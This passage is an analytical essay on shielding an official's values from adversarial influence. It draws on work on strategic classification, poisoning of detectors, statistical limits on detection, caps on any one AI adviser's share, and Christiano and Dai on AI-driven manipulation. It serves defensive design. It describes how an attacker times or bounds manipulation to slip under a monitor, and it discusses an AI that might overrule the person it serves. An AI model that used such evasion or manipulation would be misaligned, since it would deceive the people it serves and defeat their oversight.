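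The official's two faculties differ far more than two neural networks do, but they often work from the same material. When her adviser sent her five true reports about a protest movement, three of them about violent marches, she calculated that the movement was probably dangerous. She would very likely have reached the same conclusion by intuition, since she would remember the violent marches. She would have felt no confusion, because the selection had misled both faculties. They are most useful as a check when one draws on information that the adversary didn't supply, such as her own memory of a peaceful march.

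### Planning for people who adapt

Designers can also choose the rule with the adversary's response in mind and publish it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) worked out how to do this for decisions such as school admissions. Like Kerckhoffs, they don't regard secrecy as a robust solution.

Their model is a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people. The second, Contestant, sees the rule and may change his details from $x$ to $\Delta(x)$, at a cost that both players know. He makes the change if acceptance is worth more to him than it costs. Jury wants the rule to give the right answer about the original details even though it sees only the altered ones. If $h(x)$ is the right answer, Jury maximises

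$$\Pr\left[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\right].$$

Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school until parents learn that it counts and buy books nobody reads. Suppose a school wants families who own at least 100 books, and families will buy up to 40 more to get a place. The school should then require 140. Families who already own 100 will buy the other 40, but those who own 90 would need 50, which is more than they are willing to buy.

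The same reasoning supports a stricter threshold for the official. Suppose that coaching can make her answer look up to 6 points better than her values. To catch a real fall of 14 points, the designers must then flag an apparent fall of 8. With noise of 5 points and an exact fixed record, lowering the threshold from 14 to 8 raises the false-alarm rate from about one check in 200 to one in nine. The school avoids this problem because qualified families can buy books too, but nobody coaches an honest official, so the stricter rule would falsely flag her more often.

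A more helpful result from the model is that, when each further unit of change in an attribute takes the same effort, the best rule weights attributes by how hard they are to fake and ignores any that people can change effortlessly. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to his malware defeats the purpose of sending it. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of how hard attributes are to change was only roughly right.

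If an adversary wants harsh decisions about dissenters, those decisions are the equivalent of the link. So conduct in office should count for more than stated values, especially in the kinds of cases a rival would most want to influence.

Finding the best rule is hard in general. Hardt and colleagues show that when costs follow no convenient pattern, even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it if, as most computer scientists believe, P ≠ NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method is guaranteed to find even a locally optimal rule. These results concern the worst case, and if a scheme has only a dozen possible rules, its designer could compare them all.

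A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how much harder it is to change someone's answer to one question while keeping their answers to related questions the same. Teng and colleagues' chatbot moved people's ratings of immorality much more than their ratings of punishment, but they hadn't asked it to keep the punishment ratings unchanged. An experiment could give some persuaders that extra task and measure how much less they changed the target rating. If the extra task made little difference, related questions would add little protection, however many the designers asked.

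## Judging the whole scheme and limiting influence where it fails

A full scheme might combine a questionnaire, a fixed record, random examinations and a log of what the official reads. Designers who study these parts one at a time can easily miss a campaign that gets past all of them. Kloft and Laskov describe a general procedure for analysing the security of a learning system that can, with small changes, be used to judge the whole scheme.

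### Four steps

Kloft and Laskov believe that experiments alone can't show that a system is secure. An experiment measures what usually happens, but security depends on the worst an opponent could cause. They also doubt that one analysis could cover every attack, so they analyze a specific attack on a specific method in four steps. The table applies these steps to the official, in a scheme with a monthly questionnaire, a fixed record of 70, a threshold of 15 points and noise of 5.

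| Step | What the designers write down | In the official's case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and control | What the adversary wants, knows and can change | He wants her to ban one march in mid-June. He knows the questions, the record and the threshold, and he controls one of her advisers |
| Limits | What he can't do, or can't afford to do | He can't alter stored answers, and he will add at most 5 percentage points to the chance of an alarm |
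| Best response | The plan that gains him most within those limits | Influence her after the June questionnaire and let the effect fade before July's |
| Gain | The most that this plan can achieve | The questionnaire sets no limit |

Designers who skipped the first step might assume that he wanted to change her permanently. They would then correctly report that he could move her by about 7 points by the end of the year, but that figure is irrelevant to the march.

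The gap is easy to fix. If she also has to answer the questions on the day she signs any order against a march, he must get her through that check too, and the limit is again about 7 points. The designers should then repeat the third step, because he may try to change her decision without changing her answers, for example by convincing her that these marchers are criminals and don't count as dissenters.

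Each limit in the second step also needs somebody to enforce it. "He can't alter stored answers" is only an assumption until the designers can say who keeps the file and how that person would notice a change.

The third step is the hardest to apply to people. Kloft and Laskov could prove which attack was best against their simplest detectors. Against a more complicated one, they could only calculate the best single move at each turn and simulate where a series of such moves led. Nobody can prove which way of persuading the official works best. A search by software, or by people paid to beat the scheme, finds only the best of the plans it tries. The adversary could gain at least that much and possibly more, so designers shouldn't report the result as a maximum.

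### Trying it on volunteers

Someone has to test the plans on people, but testing them on real officials would cause the harm the scheme is meant to prevent. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers and use a topic that doesn't affect them, such as how an imaginary town should divide a park between old trees and playgrounds.

The volunteers would answer questions about the park for several weeks so that the researchers could measure how much their answers normally vary. An adviser would then send them true reports about parks. One group would get a fair selection, another would get one that favoured trees, and a third would get one that favoured playgrounds. The researchers would assign volunteers to groups at random, regardless of their first answers. This avoids the problem in Teng and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale.

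One team would run the check. A second team, which knew the check's rule, would choose the slanted reports and try to move people as far as possible without raising an alarm. The group with the fair selection would show how often the check flags people nobody has manipulated. To have an 80% chance of telling an alarm rate of 10% from one of 5%, the researchers would need about 435 people in each group.

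Volunteers can agree beforehand to a study in which somebody may try to change their opinion by selecting true facts, and in which they will learn the details only at the end. This isn't fully informed consent, but telling them which group they are in would spoil the experiment. An ethics committee should approve the topic, set the largest change in opinion it will accept and have the power to stop the study. Afterwards, the researchers should show each volunteer what the adviser left out, offer to delete their data, and ask the questions again a month later. If the answers haven't returned to what they were before the study, the researchers should tell the volunteers and the committee, and stop using the method. They can publish how far opinions moved and which rules detected the change without publishing the most persuasive selections.

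The results wouldn't apply directly to officials. Volunteers who know someone may be trying to influence them will probably be more careful, while opinions about an imaginary park are probably easier to change than convictions about dissenters. The experiment is better suited to comparing checks. If the same team can shift volunteers' opinions by 12 points under one rule and by 4 under another, the second rule is probably the better choice for officials too.

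### The limit that no test escapes

However good the search for weaknesses, there is a limit to what any test can do with a given set of records. It depends on the total variation distance, which Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, define for two probability distributions. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records that honest change produces and $P_1$ the distribution that manipulated change produces. The distance is

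$$\|P_0 - P_1\|_{TV} = \sup_{B}\,|P_0(B) - P_1(B)|,$$

where $B$ can be any set of possible records, such as "all records in which her last answer is below 60". The formula finds the set whose probability differs most between honest and manipulated officials, and the distance is that difference. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A test amounts to a choice of which records to flag. If it flags the set $B$, its false-alarm rate is $P_0(B)$ and its miss rate is $1 - P_1(B)$. Adding them gives

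$$P_0(B) + 1 - P_1(B) \;\ge\; 1 - \|P_0 - P_1\|_{TV}.$$

The best possible test reaches this limit by flagging every record that is more probable under manipulation than under honest change.

Suppose the only record is one answer with noise of 5 points, and honest officials are at 70 while manipulated ones are at 65. The best way to separate them is to flag every answer below 67.5. About 69% of manipulated officials and 31% of honest ones give such an answer, so the distance is 0.38, and no test can bring the two error rates to a total below 62%. Designers can trade one error for the other, but if they allow only 5% false alarms, they miss 74% of manipulated officials, which raises the total to 79%.

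Bates and Tecchio also explain the distance in terms of pairs. If the distance is 0.38, every manipulated official can be paired with an honest one so that 62% of the pairs have exactly the same record. An examiner who sees only those records has no basis for treating the two officials in such a pair differently. This is true however intelligent the examiner is, so replacing a human panel with a very capable AI system would help only if the panel had been using the records badly.

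More records of the same kind sometimes help. If the official stays at 65 for a year and the noise is independent, averaging twelve answers raises the distance from 0.38 to about 0.92. But when the overlap comes from honest drift, as in the earlier example of a push of 0.1 points a month, the distance is still 0.38 after 100 perfect readings.

The adversary has some control over $P_1$. If he makes the two distributions identical, a test that flags 5% of honest officials will also flag 5% of manipulated ones, which is no better than guessing. Even if he only keeps the distance between the distributions to 0.05, manipulation raises the chance of an alarm by at most 5 percentage points under any possible test of those records.

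The designers can then collect different records. Two officials who give the same answers may have very different reading logs. Adding the logs may make it easier to distinguish manipulated officials from unmanipulated ones, and it can't make it harder. The logs won't help if the adversary has slanted the available evidence itself and both officials' advisers selected fairly from it. If no record the designers can feasibly collect distinguishes the two groups, they can only limit how much influence anyone can have.

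### Why a limited share of the inputs helps

Kloft and Laskov's model shows why this can work. An attacker who supplies every new data point can move a detector with a fixed window as far as he likes. Kloft and Laskov then suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability $v$ and from an honest source otherwise.

Suppose the average has already moved $D$ tolerances from where it began. A hostile point at the edge of the tolerance pulls it one tolerance further out, divided by the size of the window. An honest point pulls it back by $D$ on average, divided by the same number, because the honest points are still centred on the start. The average stops moving, in expectation, when the two pulls balance:

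$$v = (1-v)\,D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The attacker can approach this limit but can't pass it in expectation, however long he continues. With a window of 100 points and a fifth of the inputs, he gets halfway to the limit after about 86 inputs. Sending 500 hostile points alone would move the detector by 5 tolerances, but the same points mixed with 2,000 honest ones move it by only about 0.25 tolerances.

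Suppose the official's view is a running average of the advice she takes seriously, and she dismisses any advice more than 20 points from her current view.

| Adversary's share of the advice | Limit in tolerances | Limit in points |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 0.05 | 1 |
| One fifth | 0.25 | 5 |
| One half | 1 | 20 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 40 |
| Four fifths | 4 | 80 |

Nobody has shown that people's values behave like this, and one memoir may change a person more than a hundred reports would, so the point figures are only illustrations. The more useful result is that the limit rises slowly while the adversary's share is small and steeply once it exceeds half.

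The result also assumes that the honest inputs stay centred where they began, which is doubtful for advice. Honest advisers may read the same slanted news as the official, or start telling her what she seems to want to hear. Suppose their advice follows her by a fraction $f$ of the distance she has moved. Each honest input then pulls her back by only $(1-f)D$, and the limit becomes

$$D = \frac{v}{(1-v)(1-f)}.$$

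An adversary who controls a fifth of the inputs could then move her by 10 points if the honest advisers follow her halfway, and by 25 if they follow her four-fifths of the way. If they follow her completely, there is no limit to how far the adversary could move her. The scheme therefore needs some advisers who don't know her current view and whose careers don't depend on pleasing her.

Kloft and Laskov make another assumption that they themselves call artificial, which is that the detector accepts every honest point however far the average has moved. In practice, a detector that has moved far enough starts rejecting honest points, and then less pulls it back. They deal with this by capping the false-alarm rate at $\alpha$. If the detector would reject more than that share of honest points, its operators restore an earlier safe version and temporarily stop it from learning. The expected displacement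 is then at most

$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a fifth of the inputs and a cap of 5%, the limit rises only from 0.25 to about 0.32. A comparable rule for the official would count how often she dismisses advice from people she trusted when she took office. If she starts rejecting much of it, someone should look into why before she makes more large decisions. Operators can't restore a person the way they can restore a detector, so they would have to act early.

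### What the limits cost

A cap of 20% on any one AI system's share of the official's advice requires at least five systems. If the adversary controls two of the five, he has 40% of the inputs and can move her by 0.67 tolerances. With three, he can move her by 1.5. Five assistants built on the same underlying model may have the same faults, so the designers should probably count them as one. If a single program summarises the advice of all five, it supplies all of her advice, even though each of the five stays within the cap.

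The cap will sometimes make her decisions worse, because she will have to consult weaker systems even when one is right far more often than the others. But people may rely on one system for reasons other than its quality. Forethought, a research group, warns that people may keep trusting an early, imperfect tool after better ones exist, and may be unable to tell that a tool is unreliable. In the extreme case, all of a person's information reaches her through the AI systems she uses directly. A cap is easiest to introduce before officials depend on one system.

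The limit on influence also restricts honest persuaders. In the model, a truthful source with a fifth of the inputs can't move the decision-maker by more than 5 points either, even if it is right and every other source is wrong. She can still learn when several independent sources change their advice, since the centre of the honest inputs then moves. But the first person to see that a common view is mistaken, who may be the person she most needs to hear, will have trouble convincing her.

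Shared authority requires other people to agree before the decision-maker can act, but it doesn't restrict what she hears. Suppose an adversary has an independent 20% chance of winning over each official.

| Who must approve an order | Chance that he can force one through | Chance that he can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 20% |
| Two out of three | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.8% | 49% |

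Requiring all three officials to agree protects very well against a harmful order, but an adversary who wants to block a good one needs to win over only one official. A majority rule halves both risks. A government could require unanimity to ban a march and a simple majority to lift the ban. The calculation fails if all three officials use the same adviser, and shared authority of any form slows decisions in an emergency.

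Reversible decisions limit the harm when everything else has failed. If a ban on marches expires after 60 days unless the officials renew it, one corrupted decision does less damage, and the inquiry has time to look at how they reached it. However, some decisions, such as ordering soldiers to shoot, can't be reversed. Others, such as a promise not to prosecute dissenters who come forward, lose most of their value if the next official can withdraw them.

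In the discussion of his essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that people's failures to work out what they want would reduce the future's potential value by about 20%. He attributed half of that loss to mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and thought the main danger there was that people would permanently lock in a poor view. He was therefore inclined to support "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50%. Neither offered a calculation, but the case for keeping decisions reversible holds under either estimate.

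### Separating deliberation from competition

In the essay itself, Christiano argues for a more ambitious limit. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and working out disagreements with each other, and "competition" to mean activities such as making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition rewards people for adopting whatever views spread best or help them win, and he fears that AI will make this pressure much stronger before people have worked out what they want.

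One response is to pause competition while people think. Christiano thinks this would be hard, since the pause would have to cover economic development as well as war. He would rather separate competition from deliberation. People could have AI systems earn money and defend them, take their time to decide what they value, and then tell the systems how to use the influence the systems had gathered. If the systems are loyal and competent, what people decide won't depend much on who was winning in the meantime.

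Persuasion is hard to fit into this plan. People need to talk to each other to learn and to settle disagreements, but anyone can mislead the others by carefully choosing what to mention. Christiano has no clean solution, but he suggests that people might agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, or that groups might think separately for a long time before meeting again, though some groups may have become hostile by then.

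Christiano also admits that competition helps keep people's reasoning sound. A community with very bad habits of reasoning will normally lose influence to others, but under his plan it would keep its resources. Dai suggested that good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because the societies that had them conquered others or lived better, and that without such pressure these habits might drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent decline. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of it, but said he was seeing severe decline at present.

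Separation might also fail because the careful thinkers lose influence. Joe Carlsmith argues that good values may be inherently worse at competing than values that favour growth and power for their own sake, even if AI systems do what their owners want. People who spent years thinking in safety could then reach wise conclusions but have little influence left to act on them.

A government can adopt a small part of the idea now. The AI system that helps the official win political fights shouldn't also choose what she reads about dissenters, because what helps her win may differ from what she needs to know. Separate staff, with a separate system and budget, could prepare that material. This costs more, and some facts will reach her late because each office assumes the other has sent them.

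### Letting protected people reflect

Dai has proposed protecting the deliberation itself. An AI system's ultimate goal would refer to what a group of idealised people would conclude after long reflection. These people might be detailed computer simulations of human brains, placed together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment where no powerful outsider could manipulate them. Running such simulations would take far too many resources at present, so the designers would tell the system that learning from actual people is a good way to serve the goal until that changes. If those people later became corrupted, the system might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what the protected group would have concluded.

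This would mean the AI system might eventually overrule the official. That would help if an adversary had changed her values, but it would be a serious danger if the system had misunderstood what the protected group would want.

One researcher objected that he would often trust people in a situation more than people reasoning about it from somewhere safe. Christiano answered that the protected people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgment, and the researcher accepted this. Another commenter distrusted reflection altogether and thought gut feeling was the real safeguard, for example against a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of situations and may be no guide outside that range.

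Another objection is that reflection may not lead to one answer. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* points out that small differences in what counts as being "perfectly wise and informed" might lead the same person to confidently adopt very different values. That person's idealised values would then be under-defined, because no single account of them would be uniquely correct. If the official ended at 40 under one set-up and at 90 under another, equally reasonable one, the designers would have to choose between the set-ups, and an adversary who knew where each one led could make that choice for them.

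The same difficulty affects a version that a government could try today, in which the official spends a month with old colleagues and books before an important decision. Whoever arranges the month controls nearly everything she hears. In Kloft and Laskov's formula, the limit on displacement grows without bound as the share of input that the attacker controls approaches 1, so a retreat that one person organises may be more dangerous than her ordinary working life. She should choose some of the company and reading herself and let several other people choose the rest.

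### Who can afford isolation

The simplest limit is to cut off all outside influence, including from other people, since they might be relaying messages from an adversary's system. Dai noted that this suits people who think their values are finished but harms those who still want to learn. An official who thinks she may be wrong about dissenters needs arguments, memoirs and people who disagree with her, and an adversary could use any of these to manipulate her.

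If people can choose how much protection they get, the most certain people will be the best protected. Suppose one official is sure that dissenters deserve a weight of 20, and another favors 70 but is still thinking about it. After ten years of attempted manipulation, the first is still at 20, and the second could have moved to any weight. A government that rewarded officials for stable answers would tend to promote the first, whether or not she was right.

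Filters that block only suspicious messages are less drastic. Christiano doesn't think defending people against manipulative messages is particularly hard in principle, but he thinks it may still be too hard for civilization to cope with. He argues that a defender with equally good AI can predict a message's effect about as well as the attacker who chose it. Dai describes a hard case in which the attacker imitates an ordinary conversation about ethics, generates many natural replies, and always picks the one that moves the target furthest. The defender sees only the replies the attacker picks. Christiano expects the defender to notice after several replies that they all push the same way, but honest people with a firm view also push the same way every time.

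Dai is also concerned about what filters would do to honest people. If the official's colleagues have systems that treat unexpected opinions as a sign of manipulation, she may hesitate to tell them she has changed her mind. People's views would then develop in directions the filters allowed, and anyone who tried to improve the filters might look like an attacker.

For an official who still wants to learn, capping each source's influence is probably better than isolating her. She can still hear from people who disagree with her, while the other limits reduce what any one of them can do through her. She remains easier to manipulate than the colleague who stopped listening, so her government should expect to spend more on protecting her.
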